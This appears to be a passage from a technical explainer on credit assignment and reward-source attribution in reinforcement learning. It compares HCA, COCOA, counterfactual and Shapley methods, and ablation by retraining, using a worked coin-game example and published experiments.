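Harutyunyan and colleagues tested HCA on three small problems, averaging results over 100 runs of each. In the first, every state of a chain offers a shortcut to the goal, and HCA learned to take it faster than a standard method. In the second, only the first action matters, but its effect stays hidden until the end. Bootstrapping failed on this problem, and random rewards along the way (with a standard deviation of 2) disrupted Monte Carlo estimation more than they disrupted HCA. In the third, two actions usually led to different states, whose rewards averaged 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1.5. HCA again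 learned faster, except when the agent couldn't tell the two states apart.

A variant of HCA conditions on the total return instead of a later state. It still learned faster when the two states looked alike, but its derivation assumes that every possible return could have followed every action. This is false at the fork, where only the safe route leads to the second coin. With exact probabilities, the variant gives the risky route an advantage of 0.11 and the safe route 0.81. The true advantages are 0.02 and −0.20, so the variant favours the wrong route.

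The classifier is also hard to train, because the correct hindsight probabilities change whenever the policy does. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) found that the classifier had trouble tracking these changes, although HCA with exact probabilities clearly outperformed the standard method. Suppose an irrelevant action's probability has risen from 50% to 90%, but the classifier still outputs 50%. The ratio is then 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 instead of 1, so the action appears to prevent rewards that it doesn't affect. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler et al., 2021) proposed giving the classifier the current policy as a starting point, and Schubert's experiments support this.

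### Contribution coefficients at the fork

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, ask how an action changes the chance of a rewarding outcome, not of a particular state. Their method, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), defines the contribution coefficient of an action a in state s to an outcome u as:

w(s, a, u) = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1

If an outcome can occur several times, expected counts replace the probabilities. A coefficient of 0 means that the outcome is as likely after this action as it is under the policy as a whole, and a coefficient of −1 means that the action rules the outcome out.

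At the fork, the gem's probability is 0.5 on the risky route and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 under the policy, so its coefficient is 0.5/0.45 − 1 = +0.11. The second coin's probability is 1 on the safe route and 0.1 under the policy, so its coefficient is 1/0.1 − 1 = +9.

| Reward | Component value at the fork | Coefficient, risky | Coefficient, safe | Part of advantage, risky | Part of advantage, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
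| First coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gem | 1.46 | +0.11 | −1 | +0.16 | −1.46 |
| Second coin | 0.09 | −1 | +9 | −0.09 | +0.81 |
| Trap | −0.45 | +0.11 | −1 | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| Total | 1.10 | | | +0.02 | −0.20 |

The agent already has the first coin at the fork, so neither route can affect it. Before that, any action would have a coefficient of 1/1 − 1 = 0, because the coin is certain. (The trap's penalty arrives together with the action. Both HCA and COCOA treat immediate rewards separately, but the arithmetic comes out the same.)

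The last two columns multiply each component value by its coefficient, which connects the two senses of contribution. A large coefficient can belong to a small reward. The second coin's +9 amounts to 0.81 points, while the gem's −1 amounts to −1.46 points for the safe route. Subtracting the safe column from the risky one gives the same list as the reward difference explanation from a critic with separate outputs, so an accurate critic of that kind already contains this information.

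### Why the outcome is the reward and not the state

A state usually records details that have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose the agent in the coin game sets off with its left or right foot at random, and the state records which. The state at the gem includes this record, so in every run that finds the gem, HCA's ratio is 2 for the foot the agent used, which gets credit, and 0 for the other, which gets blame. These errors cancel over many runs, but they add a lot of noise. If the outcome is defined only as "a reward of 4", both feet have a coefficient of 0.

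Meulemans and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where each sequence of actions leads to its own state, HCA's updates are identical to those of REINFORCE, a basic method that credits every action with all the reward that follows it. They also prove that updates are less noisy when the outcome reveals less about earlier actions, provided that the outcome still determines the reward. The second proof covers only a single decision with a single reward time, but simulations on randomly generated trees showed the same pattern.

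In their main experiment, an agent moves along a track where it can pick up a key at the first step. It then collects apples of varying value and, if it has the key, opens a door to a treasure at the end. The door was 100 steps from the key, and they ran the experiment with 30 random seeds. With exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as did a method with perfect action values. HCA did barely better than REINFORCE even with exact probabilities, because the state records whether the agent has the key and HCA therefore linked picking up the key to every apple. When neural networks had to learn the coefficients, COCOA still learned from fewer episodes than the alternatives, including a method that learned action values.

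Identifying an outcome by its reward works poorly when different objects give the same reward. COCOA did noticeably worse when some apples were worth as much as the treasure. The coin game has this problem too, because both coins are worth 1. Suppose the agent chose its route at the start, before the first coin. Without discounting, the safe route would bring two rewards of 1, and the policy would bring 1.1 of them on average. The safe route's coefficient for "a reward of 1" would be 2/1.1 − 1 = +0.82 for both coins. The total effect would be correct, but the first coin would get credit that belongs to the second.

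A second version of COCOA avoids this by using features from a learned reward model as outcomes, and equal rewards hardly affected it. When the reward terms have labels, it would be simpler to use the label and the object as the outcome.

COCOA's basic form uses no critic. Like HCA, it learns a classifier, but its classifier predicts the action from the current state and the later reward. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) replaces the learned model with frequency counts, which makes its test exact but less general.

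### Holding luck fixed

COCOA's coefficients average over everything that could happen after an action, so they can't show whether the agent would have done better in one particular run with the same luck.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because her partner, Megan, turns out to be excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce Alice's mistakes. A value estimate that accounted for Megan's skill in hindsight would already predict a win, so Alice's actions would get almost no credit.

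Their method, counterfactual credit assignment (CCA), summarizes the rest of the run in a hindsight statistic Φ and calculates:

advantage = return − V(state, Φ)

The statistic has to predict the return but must not reveal anything about the action. If it did, the value estimate would include the action's effect, and that effect would be counted as luck.

Suppose the coin game fixes what lies on the risky route before the agent chooses, and reveals it after every run. With rewards discounted back to the fork, the risky route gets these advantages:

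| On the risky route | Return | Ordinary advantage | Advantage with luck fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | 3.24 | +2.14 | +0.23 |
| Trap | −2.00 | −3.10 | −0.29 |
| Nothing | 0 | −1.10 | −0.09 |
| Average | 1.12 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The averages agree, but the spread is ten times smaller when luck is held fixed. The game has to reveal what lay on the risky route even after safe runs. Otherwise, Φ could not include that information, because it would be available only when the agent had taken the risky route.

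CCA trains four networks. One chooses actions, one produces the statistic, one estimates the value from the state and the statistic, and one predicts the action from the statistic. Training pushes the network that produces the statistic to make that prediction impossible. The network that estimates the value is a new critic with access to the future, so its estimates do not explain those of an ordinary critic.

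Mesnard and colleagues used a similar task with a key, ten apples and a door worth 1 point. When the apples were worth 1 or 10 points each, depending on the episode, a standard actor-critic method needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while CCA solved the task quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1 point, the standard method and CCA both solved the task, but HCA struggled. In a simpler problem with almost no random noise, CCA did worse than ordinary training because its statistic still contained a little information about the action, so CCA treated some of the agent's own success as chance.

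### Dividing credit among a run's actions

An action's effect can depend on the agent's other actions. For example, when reaching a treasure requires both getting a key and opening a door, crediting each action with its separate effect counts the treasure twice. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) addresses this by using Shapley values to divide the credit among the actions of one run.

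Their procedure has four steps:

1. Record a run and its return.
2. Choose a set of the run's actions and replace them with actions from a baseline policy.
3. Simulate the altered run. As long as its state and action match the recorded ones, reuse the recorded result. Where they differ, draw a new one.
4. Subtract the altered run's return from the recorded return, and combine these differences over many sets, using Shapley weights, to get each action's credit.

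If the baseline policy never picks up keys or opens doors, picking up the key and opening the door each get half the treasure's value. In general, the credits add up to the recorded return minus the return of a run in which the baseline chose every action. If the baseline is the agent's own policy, this total averages zero. The credits are for actions, not reward sources, so they can't replace component values.

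Each credit also depends on the baseline. In a run that finds the gem, the choice at the fork gets 0.23 if the baseline is the agent's own policy, 2.34 if it always takes the safe route, and 0 if it always takes the risky one. Li and colleagues found the same dependence in a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the baseline took random actions, nearly every step of a 13-step solution got similar credit, which fell only after the door. When the baseline could navigate but not use keys, the steps after the door got almost no credit.

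The test also requires choosing whether to redraw chance outcomes or keep them fixed. When the agent takes the safe route, step 3 draws a new outcome for the risky one, so on average the safe choice gets −0.20. If the game had fixed the outcome in advance and the gem was there, the safe choice should get −2.11. The procedure can use that outcome only if the simulator stores it in its state. Both versions of the game have the same probabilities, and Mesnard and colleagues point out that data from runs usually can't distinguish between such causal models.

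The method needs a simulator that can return to earlier states. With M altered runs per recorded run of T steps, it takes (1 + M)T steps. For the 13-step solution, Li and colleagues used 4,096 altered runs, or up to about 53,000 simulated steps. Training needed far fewer per episode:

- **Skill or luck:** The first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where the last action determines the reward or to one where chance does. Across 50 seeds, several other methods did as well or better without noise, but the new method did best when the rewards had noise with a standard deviation of 3. It used one altered run per episode.
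- **Combination lock:** The agent has to make up to 25 correct moves in a row while resisting smaller immediate rewards. Every run started with one successful example. Only the new method, combined with replaying the most important stretches of play, still worked beyond 10 moves. With 16 altered runs per episode, it needed fewer episodes but not fewer simulated steps.
- **One action that matters:** In a 100-step task with heavy noise, only the first action affected the final reward. The new method succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for proximal policy optimization.

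These are small problems designed to make credit assignment hard, and Li and colleagues leave Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

Computing the credits requires no critic if the altered runs continue to the end, as they did in these experiments. If the runs stop early, a critic can estimate the remaining rewards, but this adds some bias. With a discount of 0.99 and a mixing parameter of 0.95, the bias in an action's credit could be up to 1.7 times the critic's largest error.

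Some methods for language-model agents do not use a simulator. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes C3, which replaces one turn of a conversation with a default and has a language model estimate how the rest would have gone. The credits C3 assigns therefore depend on both the default and the model's predictions.

### Contributions and the critic's preferences

Exact contributions show which rewards make one action better than another, but the critic's estimates may favour an action by a different amount. At the fork, the contributions favour the risky route by 0.02 − (−0.20) = 0.22. A critic that values the gem at 5.6 instead of 4 gives the risky route 1.77 and the safe route 0.90, a difference of 0.87. The contributions cannot explain the remaining 0.65, which is a residual for the choice, like the residual for a state's value.

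This comparison can also miss errors. A critic that overvalues the first coin by 0.11 also overvalues the start state, but its estimates at the fork can be correct because the coin is gone by then. Even before the fork, an action that doesn't affect the coin has a coefficient of 0 for it, however wrong the critic's estimate of the coin's value is.

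## Removing one reward source, with and without retraining

Another way to measure what a reward contributes is to remove it and see how the value changes. The change depends on what we retrain afterwards. Suppose we remove the gem's payout from the coin game. If we keep the old critic, its output stays the same. With accurate retraining, the value falls by 1.18 if we train a new critic for the old policy, and by 0.16 if we train both a new policy and a new critic.

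### Reading the unchanged critic

The quickest test involves no training. We either set the gem's payout to zero or delete the gem from the state, and then read the critic's output.

Setting the gem's reward to zero cannot change the critic's output, because the critic's only input is the state, and the gem looks the same with or without a reward. The critic still outputs 2.10, although the true value under the old policy has fallen from 1.63 to 0.45. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) calls such a stored estimate a cached value, which changes only through further learning. An agent that plans with a model of the environment can instead recompute its values as soon as the model includes the new reward.

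A critic with separate outputs, like that of MacGlashan and colleagues, is an exception. Setting the gem's weight to zero when adding the outputs immediately removes the gem's component from the total.

Deleting the gem from the state can change the critic's output, but the change is hard to interpret. If every training level had a gem, the critic never learned what to output without one, and its estimate could fall, stay the same or rise. If some training levels had no gem and the agent could see this, it probably learned to take the safe route in those levels. An accurate critic would then output 1.47 for a start state without a gem, which is 0.16 less than with the gem, even though the gem's component value is 1.18.

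Replacing an object can keep the state more realistic than deleting it. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that predict people's decisions from their past choices and rewards. Its main test replaces each participant's reward sequence with another participant's, so the rewards are still present but no longer match the choices. The paper warns that deletion and replacement are not interchangeable. In the coin game, we could replace the gem with a coin if training levels sometimes had a coin there, but the test would then measure the difference between a gem and a coin.

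### Outcome devaluation in animals

Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, to find out whether an animal's action depends on the current value of its outcome. In a typical experiment described by Daw and colleagues, hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters make the food less attractive by feeding the rats plenty of it or by pairing it with illness. They then count lever presses in a test that delivers no food, so the rats can't learn the food's new value by pressing the lever.

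Moderately trained rats press a lever less after the food it earns is devalued, while extensively trained rats keep pressing. Daw and colleagues explain the difference with two brain systems, one that plans and one that uses cached values. Whichever system's estimates are more certain controls behavior. Extensive training doesn't always lead to habits, however, since extensively trained rats that had learned two actions for two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation.

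*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports the same basic result in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. The last stage of training lasted two days for one group and seven for the other. Before one test, each mouse had free access to the flavour it had earned, and before another it had free access to a different flavour, to control for general fullness. The briefly trained mice pressed significantly less when their own flavour had lost its value, while the overtrained mice showed no significant difference.

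A critic that sees only the state caches values by design, so its failure to react to a changed payout is not evidence of overtraining. Deleting an object is closer to a real experiment, and the animal studies suggest two controls for it. One is to delete an irrelevant object of similar size, which corresponds to the other flavour in those studies. The other is to check that the deletion worked. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation can make a goal-directed action look like a habit. Similarly, a critic with memory might not react to a missing gem because its memory still contains the gem from earlier frames.

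### Retraining the critic for the same policy

Frozen-policy retraining measures how much a source contributes to the value under the agent's present behaviour. The procedure is:

1. Record runs of the fixed policy, with each reward term labelled.
2. Train a control critic on all the terms.
3. Set one term to zero in the same records and train another critic in the same way.
4. Subtract the second critic's output from the control's.

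The same recorded runs can be reused for every reward source. If the critic estimates action values, its training target must use the frozen policy's next action, not the best action under the reduced reward.

If both are trained accurately, the control critic outputs 1.63 at the start of the coin game and the critic without the gem outputs 0.45, a difference of 1.18. Subtracting 0.45 from the old critic's 2.10 instead would give 1.65, which combines the gem's contribution of 1.18 with the old critic's error of 0.47.

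### Why the parts of a linear critic add up

For a linear critic, the parts add up exactly even when the critic is wrong. Such a critic describes each state by a fixed list of features φ(s) and multiplies them by learned weights w:

V(s) = wᵀφ(s)

Temporal-difference learning settles at weights for which the average update is zero:

E[ (r + γ wᵀφ(s′) − wᵀφ(s)) φ(s) ] = 0

Here s′ is the next state. Moving the terms that contain w to one side gives a system of linear equations, A w = b, with:

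A = E[ φ(s) (φ(s) − γ φ(s′))ᵀ ]
b = E[ r φ(s) ]

If A is invertible, the only solution is w = A⁻¹b. *Concentration bounds for temporal difference learning with linear function approximation* (2013) gives the same formula for a fixed batch of data, with batch averages in place of expectations.

The rewards appear only in b. Since r is the sum of the rewards rᵢ from each source, b is the sum of the vectors bᵢ = E[rᵢ φ(s)], and therefore:

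w = A⁻¹ Σᵢ bᵢ = Σᵢ A⁻¹bᵢ

Each source has its own weights, A⁻¹bᵢ, and removing the source subtracts exactly its part from the critic's output in every state.

For example, suppose a critic for the coin game has a single feature that equals 1 in every state, and every run lasts six steps. Then A is 1 − 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.25, because five of the six steps lead to another state and the last one ends the run. The average reward per step is 2.5/6 = 0.42, so the critic outputs 0.42/0.25 = 1.67 in every state. The same calculation for each source gives 0.67 for the coin, 1.33 for the gem and −0.33 for the trap, which add up to 1.67.

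These components explain the crude critic's output, including its errors. After the agent has collected the coin, no more coins will follow, but 0.67 of the critic's output still comes from coin rewards. Rollouts would give the coin component a value of zero in that state, which is correct for the environment but doesn't match what this critic computes.

The proof requires the same features, data and discount for every source. It also requires each training reward to be the sum of the rewards from the individual sources. If two sources each give a reward of 1 on the same step and the training software clips the total to 1, the separately trained parts will add up to more than the value trained on the clipped total.

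### Why a neural network's parts may not

A neural network learns its features from all the rewards together, so removing the gem can change what the network learns about coins.

Suppose a state may contain a coin worth 1, a gem worth 4, both or neither, and all four cases are equally common. A small network can learn to detect only one kind of object. Trained on both rewards, it minimizes its error by detecting gems and adding the coin's average value of 0.5. It outputs 4.5 when there is a gem and 0.5 when there isn't. Trained without gem rewards, it detects coins instead and outputs 1 or 0.

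In a state with both objects, removing the gem's reward lowers the output by 3.5, from 4.5 to 1. In a state with only a gem, it lowers the output by 4.5. Two networks, each trained on one source, would output 4 and 1 for the state with both objects, which add up to 5 rather than the original 4.5.

If every retrained critic reached the true values, the parts would sum to the control's output, because the true value is the sum of the component values. A gap between the two means that at least one critic is inaccurate.

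### Letting the policy adapt

Full retraining removes a reward source and trains both a new policy and a new critic. It shows how the agent's prospects would differ if the designers had left that reward out. The table covers the case where training finds the best policy each time.

| Removed source | Fall with the policy frozen | Best route afterwards | New value | Fall with full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
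| Coins | 0.81 | Risky | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gem | 1.18 | Safe | 1.47 | 0.16 |
| Trap | −0.36 | Risky | 1.99 | −0.36 |
| Sum | 1.63 | | | 0.61 |

Without the gem, the agent has no reason to take the risky route. It loses the gem's 1.18, but it avoids the trap's −0.36 and collects the second coin, worth 0.66. The net loss is 1.18 − 0.36 − 0.66 = 0.16.

If the original policy was the best one for the original reward, with value V, and the removed source contributed Vᵢ, then the old policy would still have value V − Vᵢ after the removal. The best policy for the new reward does at least as well, so the value after full retraining falls by at most Vᵢ. The falls from removing each source separately therefore sum to at most V. In practice, training may fail to find the best policy, especially if the removed term was there to guide learning, so the value may fall by more than Vᵢ.

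### Substitutes, complements and Shapley values

Two reward sources are substitutes if one can make up for the loss of the other. In the coin game, the agent loses 0.16 when only the gem is removed and nothing when only the second coin is removed. It loses 0.82 when both are removed, because it then has only the first coin to collect.

Sources can also be complements, which are worth more together than separately. Suppose a side road has a toll of 3 and leads to two prizes worth 2 each, with no discounting. The trip is worth 1 with both prizes, but nothing if either is missing, because the agent then stays at home. Removing either prize lowers the value by 1, and so does removing both.

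*Effects of Structural Reward Shaping on Biophysical Properties in RL-Trained Plasmid Generators* (2026) reports such interactions in a model that designs plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. Removing a bonus for putting the parts of a gene in the right order lowered the share of designs that passed quality control from 66.9% to 19.8%. Rewarding only length, one of the remaining terms, gave 34.7%, which is higher than the remaining terms gave together. The drop from removing the bonus was smaller when the model sampled its designs more randomly, from 78.3% to 44.5%.

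Shapley values handle such interactions by averaging each source's effect over every order in which the sources could be added. The gem's contribution in the coin game depends on what is already there:

| Sources already present | Best value without the gem | Best value with the gem | Gem's contribution | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1/3 |
| Coins | 1.47 | 1.99 | 0.52 | 1/6 |
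| Trap | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1/6 |
| Coins and trap | 1.47 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 0.67. The same calculation gives 1.14 for coins and −0.18 for the trap, so the three add up to 1.63. These credits differ from component values because they average over agents that behave differently, including agents from games nobody plans to use. With a frozen policy, a source contributes the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value equals its component value.

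Retraining an agent for every possible set of m reward sources takes 2ᵐ runs, the same exponential growth that *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes for features of the state. Eleven sources require 2,048 runs, which would take a single processor 341 days at four hours per run. Sampling some of the orders reduces the number of runs, but each sampled effect includes the randomness of training.

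### Influence as a substitute for full retraining

MacGlashan and colleagues propose a much cheaper measure of how a source affects behaviour. Their ideal definition of influence compares the best action with and without source i:

influence of i in state s = ‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖

Here π* is the best policy for the full reward, and π*₋ᵢ is the best policy for the reward without source i. Calculating this exactly would require full retraining, so they approximate it in two ways with SAC-D, their critic with separate outputs.

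The first approximation considers only one step of policy improvement. It subtracts source i from the critic's total and checks how the best action changes, assuming the agent follows the old policy afterwards. At the fork in the coin game, removing the gem changes the best route from risky to safe, but the risky route remains best after removing the trap or the second coin. Full retraining would give the same answers.

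But the assumption about later behaviour can cause errors. Suppose that just before the fork, the agent can leave the game for a reward of 0.5. Going on is worth 1.01 with the gem. Without the gem, the old policy would still take the risky route, so going on appears to be worth −0.45 and leaving looks better. A retrained agent would take the safe route, which is worth 0.81, so it would still go on.

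The second approximation avoids searching for the best action when actions are continuous, such as the force of an engine. It uses the slope of the value with respect to the action:

influence = λ ‖∇ₐQ(s, ā) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖

Here ā is the policy's usual action, λ is a step size, and Q₋ᵢ is the critic's total without source i. The difference between the two totals is the critic's output for source i, so the formula measures how steeply that output changes with the action.

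A source can therefore contribute a lot of value without influencing the policy. If one output is 10 for every action, it adds 10 to the value but its slope is zero. Another output might be −(a − 1)², where a is the action. At a = 0.5 it contributes only −0.25, but its slope there is 1, so it pushes the policy towards larger actions.

In Lunar Lander, the crash penalty's influence started high and then fell, while the shaping terms for position, angle and speed remained influential throughout training. In the harder two-legged walker, the penalty for falling dominated early training, and the agents often stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore started that penalty at 1% of its normal weight and raised it gradually. Across ten training runs, this significantly increased early forward progress. The result supports their diagnosis, but they warn that outputs learned under one policy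 can't be used to predict the effects of retraining with different weights.

### Telling an effect from seed variation

A random seed determines the networks' initial weights and the agent's random choices during training. Two runs with identical rewards but different seeds can produce quite different agents, so each version of the reward is trained with n seeds. Removing each of m sources in turn then requires (m + 1)n runs, including n with the full reward.

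Retraining a model without one reward source can take a long time. *ReFIne* (2025) reports that one training run for its language models took about two days, so it tested the removal of reward terms only on its smallest model.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a formula for the number of seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level:

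n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

In this formula, V is the variance across seeds of the difference between the two versions. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the runs are independent, V is 2 × 5² = 50. It then takes 16 seeds per version to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 to detect 3 points, and 99 to detect 2 points.

Reveron-Fonseca estimated the variances from 60 runs in a grid world, using the same 30 seeds for two kinds of agent. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in the final success rate. About a hundred would have been needed if each run were classified only as having learned the task or not, because 76% of the variation in that classification came from randomness in the tests. Running more test episodes reduces this noise but not the real differences between trained agents.

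With very few seeds, even the size of the variation is uncertain. For normally distributed results, a 95% confidence interval extends 9 standard deviations either side of the average with two seeds, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they used ten.

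*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a single training run can be misleading. It trained models with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured a form of behavioural dependence. The effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under one objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the other. Every run's effect was statistically significant against its own controls. But the averages for the two objectives differ by only 0.056, with a standard error of 0.054, so the experiment doesn't establish a difference between them.

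### Two published ablations

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross an obstacle course, then removed 11 reward terms one at a time and retrained it. They trained the full version four times and calculated 90% prediction intervals, which show where one more run with the full reward would probably fall. Some of the results were:

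| Removed term | Course completed | Score | Average squared torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (90% interval) | 87% to 100% | 0.73 to 0.97 | 14,526 to 15,990 |
| Torque penalty | 1.2% | 0.00 | 31,588 |
| Penalty for abrupt changes of action | 0.2% | 0.00 | 16,136 |
| Collision penalty | 44.9% | 0.43 | 17,535 |
| Joint acceleration penalty | 92.0% | 0.81 | 16,677 |
| Torque variation penalty | 89.5% | 0.80 | 14,996 |

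A component value can't show how much a reward term helps the agent learn. The torque penalty and the penalty for abrupt changes both subtract from the reward, so their component values are negative, and removing them with the policy frozen would raise the value. But both are essential to this training procedure, since the robot could barely finish the course when it was fully retrained without them.

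Smaller effects are less certain. The 11 removals and three measures make 33 comparisons, so about three results would fall outside a 90% interval by chance. Four runs also give only a rough estimate of normal variation. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues suggest that torque variation had little effect because its coefficient was a million times smaller than the one for abrupt changes. If so, the result may not apply to a larger penalty.

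Williams, Peiros and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to roll a simulated patient over without twisting the spine. They retrained it with parts of the reward removed and tested each version 100 times on each of five body models. With the full reward, 70.2% of tests ended in a safe, complete roll. Removing the penalty for bending the spine reduced this to zero. Removing a penalty for letting the body spin on the ground reduced it only to 65.0%, but the average reward rose from 264.8 to 276.3, so comparing the two versions by reward alone would have favored the less successful one.

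The fall from 70.2% to 65.0% could be due to chance. Williams and colleagues don't report repeated training with different seeds, and the 500 tests of each version measure only how well one trained policy performs. Even if we ignore variation between training runs, the difference of 5.2 points has a standard error of about 3 points.

Whether removing a reward helps or hurts can also depend on the measure. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained a language model to use software tools and removed each of five reward terms in turn. Without the term for correct arguments, the model scored 4.2 points lower on one benchmark but higher on another, because it made tool calls more aggressively.

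### Whether a retrained critic explains the original

If a linear critic has converged, retraining it on the original data with the policy frozen splits its original output exactly between the removed reward source and the remaining rewards. Retraining a neural network instead shows what the training procedure tends to produce. The original critic is only one example of that, so the evidence about it is stronger if it is typical.

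We can check this by training several control critics on the full reward with new seeds. Suppose ten controls for the coin game output 1.65 on average at the start, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The original critic's output of 2.10 is then 4.5 standard deviations above their average. Because the controls are more accurate, removing rewards from them is unlikely to explain the original critic's error.

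If the controls instead average 2.10, the training procedure reliably produces the overestimate, and removing the gem can help locate its source. If critics trained without the gem average 0.45, they match the true value without the gem, so the overestimate of 0.47 depends on the gem's reward. The original critic probably has the same fault, and agreement in many other states would strengthen that conclusion.

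Full retraining gives weaker evidence about the original estimate because the new critic evaluates a different policy. Without the gem, the new critic's 1.47 comes entirely from coins, including one that the original agent never collected. This result helps explain why the original agent takes the risky route, but it doesn't show how the original critic's 2.10 divides among coins, gems and traps.

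A more direct test of one critic's history is to repeat its training with the same seed and change only the reward. This requires software that reproduces runs exactly, as Reveron-Fonseca's does. Even then, a small change early in training can grow into a large one later, whether or not the removed reward mattered. Repeating the run with a negligible change, such as multiplying every reward by 1.0001, would show how much of the difference comes from this instability.
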